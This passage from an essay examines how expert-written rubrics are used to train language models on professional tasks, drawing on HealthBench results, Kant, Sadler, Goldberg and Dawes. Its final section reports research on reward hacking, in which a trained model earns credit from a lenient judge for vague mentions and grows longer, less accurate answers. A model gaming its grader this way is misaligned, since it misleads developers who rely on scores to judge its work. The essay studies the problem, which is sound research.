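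Criteria that no draft meets are harder to teach. Asking the model for more answers helped with few of them. It met 17 per cent of these criteria at least once in 32 attempts, and 21 per cent in 64. It met most of them when it was shown the criterion while writing. The model then has to learn to meet them without seeing them, because employers will not attach a rubric to their requests.

The score alone can teach only so much, because reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a criterion gives 10 points for asking when the employer first decided to dismiss the employee. If none of the model's drafts include that question, the model will never earn those points. It can learn to ask by imitating a reference answer that includes the question, which is a good reason to use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

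It also explains why clients pay for tasks that their models fail but can't use tasks that the models have no chance of passing. Surge's task writers test strong models while writing a task and adjust its difficulty, aiming for tasks that models sometimes get right. Huang and colleagues had the model attempt their tasks before training and kept those with middling scores. They dropped the easy ones because the model had little to learn from them, and the lowest-scoring ones because a very low score can also mean the task or rubric is bad.

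### What the HealthBench experiment found

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 others, using criteria written by physicians. For the three versions trained with rubrics, the judge gave each response a single overall mark.

| Training method | Score on the held-out conversations |
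|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The model trained by imitation scored lowest, more than 14 points below the one trained on the physicians' rubrics. Part of the reason may be that HealthBench rewards answers for covering a list of points, which the rubric-trained models had practised. The result is therefore better evidence of how well imitation teaches a model to satisfy rubrics than of how well it teaches medicine. The table includes no model trained on preference pairs, so it offers no comparison with that method.

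Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points over plain marking, the largest improvement. Replacing it with a physician's rubric added another 3.1 points. Most of the benefit of expert knowledge in this experiment could therefore have come from one good answer per question, without a rubric.

The model-written rubrics based on reference answers did 1.1 points better than the physicians' own, but the difference may be due to chance. In a separate set of tests, the paper reports 37.2 per cent for what appears to be the same method, 1.3 points above the figure in the table. The two kinds of rubric probably performed about equally well.

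Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because rubrics written without reference answers scored 3.9 points lower. Their other results make this less clear. When they had different models write the rubrics, again without reference answers, the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o's rubrics scored highest, only 0.6 points below the physicians'. The researchers also say that their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed marking against a reference answer, but it scored only 0.3 points higher (32.0 against 31.7 per cent).

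The experiment still depended on physicians. Their knowledge reached the model through the rubrics in one version and through the reference answers in others, and it also set the standard for the test. But the results cast doubt on whether a data company should pay an expert to write criteria, when she could write an excellent answer and let a model extract the criteria from it.

That would be riskier for the employment memo, because the model would probably turn one lawyer's choices, such as her advice to wait, into requirements. A lawyer who writes the rubric herself can at least decide to accept a well-argued memo that recommends going ahead.

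Gunjal and colleagues also tested which parts of a rubric mattered. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent, so the less important criteria did help. Removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance didn't lower the score, which was 38.8 per cent without them. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. They suggest that models may be bad at writing criteria about mistakes, because anticipating mistakes takes human intuition and experience. If so, a contractor's warnings about what goes wrong could be more useful than her list of what a good answer contains, but the experiment didn't test physicians' warnings separately.

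One result does favour careful work on each task. Rubrics written for each question performed better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. General criteria miss what a specific patient needs and the mistakes that are likely on a specific question.

The experiment covered only health conversations, which are much shorter than most professional documents, and a 7-billion-parameter model that still earned little more than a third of the available points. A stronger model would already meet many of the obvious criteria and might need subtler ones, which could make experts' rubrics more valuable or just harder to write. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so a model that learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have scored higher on the test. A separate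 run on science questions is somewhat reassuring, because training with rubrics improved results by up to 7 per cent, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice test, where appealing to a judge's preferences doesn't raise the score.

### Who should write the rubrics

Surge AI makes a stronger case for human-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on about 900 tasks, mostly in business writing and scheduling, with rubrics written by experts. On tasks kept out of training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. A model about 60 times as large scored 73.9 per cent without this training.

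That is a big gain from a small number of tasks, though it comes from a single training run by Surge, which sells such tasks. The result also doesn't show that human rubrics were necessary, because Surge didn't train a second model on the same requests with model-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues compare their result with RIFL, a Meta project that combined human-written requests with synthetic rubrics. On a test of instruction following, Surge's model gained 8.4 points and Meta's 6.7. The two projects started from different models and trained them differently, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

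They also cite RubricBench, a study that found a gap of roughly 27 points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applied both. This is hard to reconcile with the near tie on HealthBench. One possible explanation is that Gunjal and colleagues' best synthetic rubrics were written with access to experts' answers. Another is that training can work despite many wrong marks, as long as better answers still score higher on average.

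When models write rubrics for finance tasks, they tend to leave out the expected values, such as the correct figure for a company's margin. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) measured how many of the criteria in experts' rubrics a model could reproduce, including these values. Its method, which uses guidance from experts, matched 80.8 per cent of the criteria in one set of tasks, 60.8 per cent in another and 40.7 per cent in a third. Earlier methods named most of the experts' points but not the values. If a criterion doesn't give the correct margin, the judge has to decide whether the figure in an answer is right. Some of the missing criteria were no loss, because the experts in the third set had listed many facts that the request didn't ask for.

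People who revise a model's rubrics tend to make them stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions by three models on 200 training examples. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human version was generally harder to satisfy, mainly because the reviser had tightened vague or permissive criteria. This matters in training because a criterion that every draft passes doesn't help the model learn which drafts are better.

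A company can also use less of its experts' time. Bansal and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, checked a judge model's scores against expert grades it had held back, and then used the same criteria for every query. Rewarding the model with both the judge's scores and an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer improved retrieval by up to 6 per cent over simpler rewards.

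General criteria may have worked here, despite their poor results on HealthBench, because rewriting a search query is a narrow task and the same few faults probably recur in most attempts. The training questions also came from Natural Questions, a general collection, rather than from Vanguard's own documents. The experiment shows that a small amount of expert grading can be reused many times, but it isn't evidence that four criteria would be enough for financial advice.

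### Later tests of rubric rewards

*Autorubric* tested expert-written criteria on another small model, using 402 requests with complicated instructions. The judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. When a different judge graded newly generated answers, the improvement shrank to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts, which would matter more to a law firm, remained unmet.

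Yazdani and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, question whether points should be added up at all. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam. Exam designers have long known that questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. A question that both groups are equally likely to get right is little help in telling them apart. The method uses a small network to predict, from each criterion's wording, how difficult it is and how well it separates strong answers from weak ones, and updates these predictions during training. It then estimates the level of quality that best explains all of an answer's marks and uses that estimate as the reward.

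Two memos with the same number of points can receive different rewards. If one meets a criterion that usually only strong memos meet, and the other earns the same points for something most memos contain, the method can give the first a higher reward.

Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four sets of tasks. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result came from one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may not be repeatable. The time savings look more dependable. Judging only the most informative criteria for each group of answers cut the amount of judging by about half, and scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. It also shortened training steps by 23.5 to 28.7 per cent, because judging was the slowest part of each step.

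A more basic problem for professional work is that the method assumes all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality. In the employment memo, opening with the conclusion has little to do with getting the deadline right, and adding useful detail can make the memo slower to read. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with such trade-offs may need more than one measure of quality. The method also replaces the lawyer's view of how much a criterion matters with an estimate of how well it indicates overall quality. An invented case could be disastrous for the employer and still be a weak sign of quality, if otherwise excellent memos contain one as often as poor ones.

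### What developers have disclosed

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, has given a fairly detailed account of how it uses rubrics. Huang and colleagues, many of whom work there, built a collection of more than 10,000. People wrote some, models wrote some, and they wrote the rest together, but the paper doesn't give separate counts. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just over 5,000 examples and raised its average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following from 65.3 to 70.5. Adding more rubrics indiscriminately brought little benefit. Training on strict instructions and creative work together often made the model worse overall, so the team trained on them in separate stages.

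The tests had little to do with law, finance or medicine. The team drew its training examples from a private collection of more than 900,000. Other researchers can download the model and read some of the rubrics, but they can't repeat the whole process.

DeepSeek has said that it used rubric-guided data to train its V4 model, which also acts as the judge. Mehta and colleagues report that Meta trained a dedicated model to apply rubrics in RIFL. That model's agreement with human graders was 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary judge model. Microsoft's researchers published their method in detail but tested it on small Qwen and Llama models, so the paper doesn't show whether Microsoft uses it in its own products.

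Much less is public about the rubrics that developers buy from data companies. Interviews with contractors identify some of the buyers, but they don't establish whether a developer trains its model on the reference answers, builds preference pairs or uses the scores as rewards. They also don't show how the developer combines the points, how many criteria it rewrites or discards, or how much of the final training mix comes from professionals.

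In the missing comparison, a developer would train the same large model twice on the same legal and financial tasks, once with rubrics written by professionals and once with rubrics written by a model. Lawyers and bankers would then judge the results without knowing which rubrics had been used. Gunjal and colleagues came closest, but they used a 7-billion-parameter model, health questions and another model as the judge.

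## What the feedback is meant to teach about judgement

The employment rubric rewards a memo for five specific things and penalises it for one. People who sell rubrics hope that a model trained on thousands of such lists will also learn some of the judgement behind them, and apply it to problems for which nobody wrote a rubric.

### The case for rubrics

Brendan Foody of Mercor told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that in many areas of law, nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem, and it exists "more in the heads of experts." A model can learn it only from its pre-training text or from data that somebody creates afterwards. If the know-how is in neither, he expects the model to struggle.

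Foody distinguished two kinds of data that experts could supply. The first is material for a model to read, such as a curriculum or the transcript of a seminar. The second is a way to measure success, such as a rubric or a test with an answer key, which lets the model attempt a problem many times and learn from every score. He considers the second kind more valuable, and when Cowen asked what he would most like to receive in the post to make models better at poetry, he chose a rubric.

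Mercor's *Legal Domain Expert*, an advertisement for a full-time job at an AI developer in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes the work similarly. It asks for a lawyer with at least five years in practice. The duties include "translating tacit legal judgment into explicit, teachable criteria" and spotting answers that read well but wouldn't survive professional scrutiny. The lawyer would work alongside the developer's researchers, so she should find it easier to settle what a vague criterion means than a contractor who knows only a codename would.

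An employment lawyer may be unable to describe her general method, but she can usually say what is wrong with a particular memo. One memo takes no account of the fact that the complaint came only a week before the planned dismissal. Another presents a clear deadline as uncertain, and a third recommends going ahead when she would have told the client to do nothing. Each fault can become a criterion. Foody told Cowen that once an expert has found a model's mistake, writing a criterion for it is relatively easy and requires no technical knowledge of AI.

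Thousands of criteria together might convey the lawyer's judgement, though no single one contains it. To score well on new cases, a model has to notice the facts that lawyers notice and give them roughly the importance that lawyers do. It can't do this by remembering what earned points on old cases. For example, a caveat about state law earns points if the request leaves out the state, but could lose them if the request names the state and the law there is settled. A model that always hedges, or never does, will do badly on half of these tasks. Trainee lawyers learn in much the same way, from a supervisor's comments on one draft after another, until they can predict the comments.

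This is a good argument, and the gains on tasks kept out of training are consistent with it, although a model could also achieve those gains by learning what rubric writers tend to reward. Cowen asked Foody when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would no longer be able to stump the best models. Foody expected that to take a long time because legal answers involve so much taste, but he thought that within two or three years Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake (Cowen guessed six months). A model could therefore stop making mistakes that an expert can easily find well before it acquired the expert's taste. Foody's account of how to write criteria explains the progress on mistakes better than it explains how a model would acquire taste.

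### What a finished memo can reveal

A model that gets better at employment memos might know more facts or follow the conventions of a legal memo more closely. It might have a better sense of which considerations matter most. Or it might have a better way of deciding, such as checking when the employer first planned the dismissal before giving advice. When people praise a lawyer's judgement, they usually mean her sense of what matters and her way of deciding.

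| What the model might learn | Example from the memo | What the score can reward | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The filing deadline | Giving the correct figures (criterion C) | Whether the model knows which figure applies to this employee |
| Conventions | Putting the conclusion first | Doing so (criterion E) | Whether the model knows when to depart from the convention |
| Priorities | Treating retaliation as the main risk | Including the points with the largest weights | Whether the memo gives them enough emphasis |
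| Process of deciding | Checking whether the decision came before the complaint | Reaching the advice the lawyer prefers (criterion B) | Whether the model weighed the facts to get there |

Facts and conventions are fairly easy to score because the evidence is in the answer, but priorities are harder. The retaliation warning earns 10 points whether it fills the opening paragraph or appears in passing on page three. The weights affect what the model learns to include when space is limited, but without a word limit it can include everything. The same rubric would test priorities much better if the employer wanted the answer in 100 words.

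A single score gives very little information about how the model decided. Suppose two models both write "wait until you have reviewed her records" and get the 6 points for criterion B. One has considered what the records might show, while the other has learned that memos about complaints earn points for telling people to wait.

The lawyer could distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that always says "wait" by writing two versions of the task. In the first, the employer attaches a dismissal letter that a director signed and dated three days before the complaint. In the second, the only evidence is a message a manager sent after the complaint, saying he wants the employee gone. If the lawyer thinks going ahead with the dismissal is defensible in the first version and reckless in the second, she can reward different advice in each. The model that always says "wait" will then lose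 points on one of them.

Training on enough pairs like this would reward a model for letting the facts determine its advice. It is probably the best way to teach a model how to decide by scoring its finished memos. But the choice of cases matters as much as the wording of the criteria. If waiting is the right advice in every task in a batch, a model can't learn from that batch when not to wait, even if the rubrics are excellent. Data companies that select tasks because a model fails them won't necessarily end up with such pairs.

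Some of the process happens outside the memo. A lawyer might phone the employer, hear an evasive answer about the employee's appraisals and change her mind. A rubric can reward a memo for asking about the appraisals, but only a task with a second exchange can test what the model does with the answer. A developer could also score the reasoning a model writes before its memo. That would give graders more to examine, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its advice.

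### Taste and the limits of a list

In his answer about poetry, Foody wanted people with exceptional taste, and their taste in the form of a rubric. Cowen objected that the philosopher Immanuel Kant had more or less defined taste as whatever a rubric can't capture, and asked whether Foody was wishing for "a free lunch."

That summary is loose but recognisable. One section of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* is headed "There is no objective principle of taste possible." Kant's *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from the opening of the same work, explains why. We decide whether something is beautiful by consulting our own feeling of pleasure or displeasure, so the judgement isn't knowledge about the object. A critic could list every feature of a poem without proving that it is beautiful. Even so, according to another translation of the work, Kant's *The Critique of Judgement*, anyone who makes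 a judgement of taste claims that it is valid for everyone.

A legal memo for an employer should keep the employer from breaking the law, and its success doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoys reading it. A poem has no such purpose, so an argument about beauty can't show that rubrics can't capture legal skill.

Kant also had a broader idea of judgement that applies more directly to law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes his definition, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. A grader needs this ability to decide whether "take further steps with care" counts as advice to wait. The lawyer can add a note explaining how to read criterion B, but the grader then has to interpret the note. However long the rubric becomes, using it takes some judgement that isn't in it. During training, a judge model supplies that judgement,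 so the model being trained learns the judge's reading of the lawyer's words.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) applies Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to the marking of university work. Some qualities that markers recognise don't have a name yet, though somebody may find one with effort. Others may be impossible to state, and people learn to recognise them only through shared experience. Mercor's "translating" is a fair description of work on the qualities that still lack a name, but it can't help with those that nobody can state.

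### Why criteria may not settle a grade

Sadler goes further than Polanyi by arguing that a list of criteria can produce the wrong grade even when teachers apply it correctly. He describes university teachers who think an essay is brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or who give a mediocre essay good marks throughout and end up with a high total. Some quietly change the separate marks until the total matches their overall view. His evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

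One of Sadler's explanations is that any list is only a sample of what could matter. Published rubrics for essays typically contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Another is that adding up marks ignores how qualities combine. The employment rubric's six criteria form 15 pairs, and any pair could make a memo better or worse than the sum of its marks reflects. Experienced markers may not add up marks at all. They might refuse a top grade to any essay that falls below a minimum on one criterion, or award one because a single quality is exceptional.

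He proposes a demanding test for a list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find outstanding work that does badly on one of the criteria, or poor work that does well on all of them. The employment rubric fails both parts of this test, because a persuasive case for going ahead loses marks and a memo that recommends destroying evidence can get full marks.

AI developers have some freedom that Sadler's teachers lack. A university tells students the criteria in advance, so it would be unfair to add one after they have handed in their essays. This concern doesn't apply to a model, so if the lawyer notices an unexpected strength in one of the drafts, she can add it to the rubric and have all of them marked again. She also writes her criteria for one memo, whereas the teachers' lists often have to cover every essay in a course. Both differences weaken the complaint that a list is only a sample,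 but they don't solve the problem of adding up the marks or help her state a quality she has no words for.

### Choosing without explaining

Foody told Cowen that if a rubric can't capture taste, preference data might, provided people with taste make the choices. *The Redundant Expert* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, similarly argues that a statistical system can infer an expert's unstated rule from many of her verdicts.

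The essay offers no experiment, but *JudgmentBench* gives the idea some support, since attorneys' choices did far better there than their rubric marks.

However, choices convey an expert's judgement slowly. A choice between two memos provides at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Marks on six criteria provide up to six bits and show where the memos differ. A developer would need many more choices to learn as much, and the experts who compared work for GDPval took over an hour on each comparison. A choice can also reflect only the differences between the two memos. If both leave out the question of when the employer decided on the dismissal, the lawyer can't use her choice to show that she wanted it.

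Sadler wants universities to reconsider overall judgement, but he acknowledges its weaknesses. Markers get tired, they become more lenient or more severe as they go, and a very good essay affects the mark of the next one. He adds that marking criterion by criterion probably suffers from some of the same problems, since each mark is still a judgement. Comparing two memos side by side should reduce the drift in standards, but it won't stop a lawyer from preferring the more polished memo for the wrong reasons.

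In replying, Foody also concedes much of Cowen's point. If the model learns taste from experts' choices, then it doesn't learn it from rubrics, which can teach only the part of an expert's judgement that she can state. Her choice also shows only which memo she preferred, not that she was right.

The two methods could work together. Sadler suggests that students judge many pieces of work as a whole and then write down their reasons, so that criteria emerge from the judging. A lawyer could likewise choose between two memos and explain her choice, and a data company could turn her explanation into a criterion. Describing a specific difference between two memos is easier than imagining everything a good memo should contain. Vanguard's researchers built four criteria in a similar way, from experts' explanations of their grades.

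### When a simple sum beats the expert

Sadler assumes that an expert's overall judgement is closer to the truth than a sum of separate marks. Research on clinical psychologists gives some reason to doubt this. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgements that 29 psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg could check these ratings against the patients' actual diagnoses.

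For each psychologist, he calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 sums predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

The reason is that people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may rate a profile differently from the way she would have rated it the day before, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a formula also loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used these equations to compare the two effects:

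psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Accuracy is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G measures how closely those two sums agree. C measures whether the part of the psychologist's judgement that no weighted sum reproduces is related to the diagnoses.

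The averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The formula's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The typical psychologist departed from the formula, losing about 0.07 through inconsistency and gaining about 0.05 through insight that a weighted sum couldn't express, and finished at roughly 0.28.

The formulas improved accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31, and simply averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings did better, at 0.35. A formula also copies any mistake that a psychologist makes consistently. If most employment lawyers overestimate the value of a long list of caveats, a rubric based on their views will award too many points for one.

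*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a more surprising finding. Dawes and a colleague replaced the weights in such formulas with random or equal ones, keeping only the direction of each, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

| What the judges had to predict | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
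|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for and whether it counts for or against, but bad at combining what they find. That is encouraging for rubrics, because the lawyer chooses the criteria and a computer does the adding. Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the importance labels from their rubrics did no harm, which fits the result for equal weights.

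The ellipse experiment is a partial answer to Sadler's point about combinations. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs, so no feature had a fixed value of its own. A plain sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct value.

### Whether memos meet the conditions

According to Dawes, these sums work only if each feature points in the same direction whatever the other features are. Higher test scores, for example, should be a good sign whether an applicant's grades are high or low. A memo's features don't always meet this condition. The warning about retaliation didn't when it was immediately followed by advice to dismiss the employee.

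Weights can matter more for a handful of memos, too. With equal weights, the four drafts from the grading example would score 3, 4, 1 and 4 out of 5. Those scores correlate closely with the original ones (0.90), but draft 2, which contains an invented case, now ties with draft 4 for first place. Dawes put his variables on a common scale before adding them, and doing that here would move draft 4 only narrowly ahead. A developer that uses the scores in training can't ignore that difference, because it determines how strongly the model learns to invent cases.

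The psychologists also made 861 judgements, each using the same 11 scores. Dawes says calculated weights need 15 or 20 cases per feature before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The lawyer's rubric, by contrast, covers one employer's question, and the next rubric will have different criteria. A developer can generate thousands of drafts answering that question, but they all concern the same legal problem. Some qualities recur, such as asking for missing facts, but the facts worth asking for change every time.

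Finally, Dawes could check most of these predictions against later outcomes, but there is usually nothing to check a memo against. He argues that simple sums are still useful in that situation, as long as people know which features matter, and gives the example of a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker without causing unnecessary injury or endangering bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on those points. Nobody could agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

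A rubric could settle some disagreements between lawyers in the same way, by separating what a memo should do from whether this memo does it. But the bullet's effects were physical, and the experts could estimate them. Sadler thinks the research on such formulas has little direct application to grading, because criteria such as "coherent" aren't measurements, people choose the weights at their own discretion, and no independent result could show that the total is wrong. He is right that the psychologists' results can't establish that a rubric score measures good advice, but they do give a developer a reason to distrust an expert's unaided overall mark.

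Some professional work comes closer to meeting the conditions. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Their predictions were correct for 74 per cent of the firms on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80 per cent. A developer could score the prediction in a credit memo against what happened to the borrower. The rest of the memo, such as its advice on loan terms, would still need a grader.

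### Approval and outcomes

Experts can approve of a judgement that turns out to be useless. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors recorded specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The patients all later died, and the overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long they lived. A statistical model that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

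This supports asking experts for separate observations, as a rubric does. But the researchers could learn which observations were useful, and how much weight to give them, only because they knew how long each patient had lived. If they had instead asked other doctors to approve the severity ratings, the doctors might have agreed with them, and the researchers might never have learned that the ratings did not predict survival.

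The points in the employment rubric record what one lawyer approves of. Criterion B is worth 6 points because she thinks employers should wait, not because of any comparison between employers who waited and those who didn't. If several lawyers agreed, her view would be more credible, but it would still be an opinion about advice whose results nobody had checked.

The line between approval and outcomes isn't sharp, because some of the "outcomes" in these studies were also opinions, such as the teachers' ratings of their students. These opinions were useful because they came later, from people who knew more. A data company could similarly ask lawyers to write tasks from closed cases, where they know whether the employee sued and what the employer paid.

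Such cases would be hard to use. Lawyers have to keep their clients' affairs confidential. A single result also proves little, because an employer can follow sound advice and still lose. The developer would need many similar cases in which employers had received different advice and followed it. Advice against dismissing an employee is the hardest to assess, because when it works nobody sues, and there may be no record that the memo prevented anything.

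## How a model can raise its score without doing better work

Developers rarely learn how a memo's advice turned out, so they can easily mistake a rising rubric score for better work. Some of the rise may be reward hacking, which can happen without the model intending it. If a vague sentence happens to earn points, training reinforces it whether or not it helps the employer.

A memo's score can be misleading because the judge model credits a criterion the memo doesn't meet. The score can also mislead when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits an important part of the work, which then gets worse as the score rises. A better judge would correct the wrong marks but couldn't supply the missing criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

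### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each field they ran the training twice, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers again, but their marks were not used in training. On answers from before training, GPT-OSS-120B's marks matched the panel majority's on 92 per cent of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini's marks matched on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

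Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Training judge | Share rejected at first | Share rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
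| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may occur because the model runs out of real improvements to make, so mistakes form a larger share of the new credits even if they don't become more common. But the answers also stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

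Larger models had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rejected share rose by about 25 percentage points for the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

### Credit for a passing mention

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake the judge had made. The examples below apply their categories to the employment memo.

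| The judge's mistake | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The memo names two documents and gets the 3 points for listing three |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The memo says that timing is sensitive after a complaint and gets the 6 points for telling the employer to wait |
| Accepts a related point in place of the specific one | 29.4% | The memo says that employers should keep retaliation law in mind and gets the 10 points for identifying the risk in this dismissal |

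A memo whose only content was those three weaknesses would score 19 out of 26, or 0.73, while draft 1, which was short but sound, scored 0.69. In the last example, the judge credited a passing mention as analysis, and a model can produce such mentions without considering the employer's situation.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions, so better-worded criteria might help with either judge. In about a third of all the mistakes, the criterion required two or more things together and the judge accepted fewer. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing would prevent some of these.

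Fan and Yoon tested whether an answer needs the content a criterion asks for to earn credit. They took 1,000 medical answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that criterion asked for, leaving the generic statements. Two models judged the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively.

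Some of the original credits must have been wrong, since deleting content can't affect a credit if the content was never there. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the credit, so the model would gain nothing by asking.

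These findings depend on the panels being right, and the panels are also made up of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, one of PRBench's measures of agreement. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so when the panel rejects a credit it gave, it isn't clear which of them an expert would agree with. The 15 to 28 per cent in the table could therefore include many ordinary disagreements. Counting only unanimous rejections makes it less likely that a deserved credit is counted as a mistake, unless all three panel members make the same error.

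### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
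|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 per cent to avoiding errors or other problems. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. A rubric writer can list most of what an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong, bloated or irrelevant.

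The employment rubric has the same weakness. Suppose a model writes a nine-page memo that includes every risk on the lawyer's list, both filing deadlines and a request for fifteen documents. It also includes sections on defamation, disability law and unpaid wages, some of them wrong. The advice to wait appears on page seven, so an employer who stops reading on page three might dismiss the employee that afternoon. The memo still scores 0.92, well above draft 1, because it loses only the 2 points awarded for opening with the conclusion.

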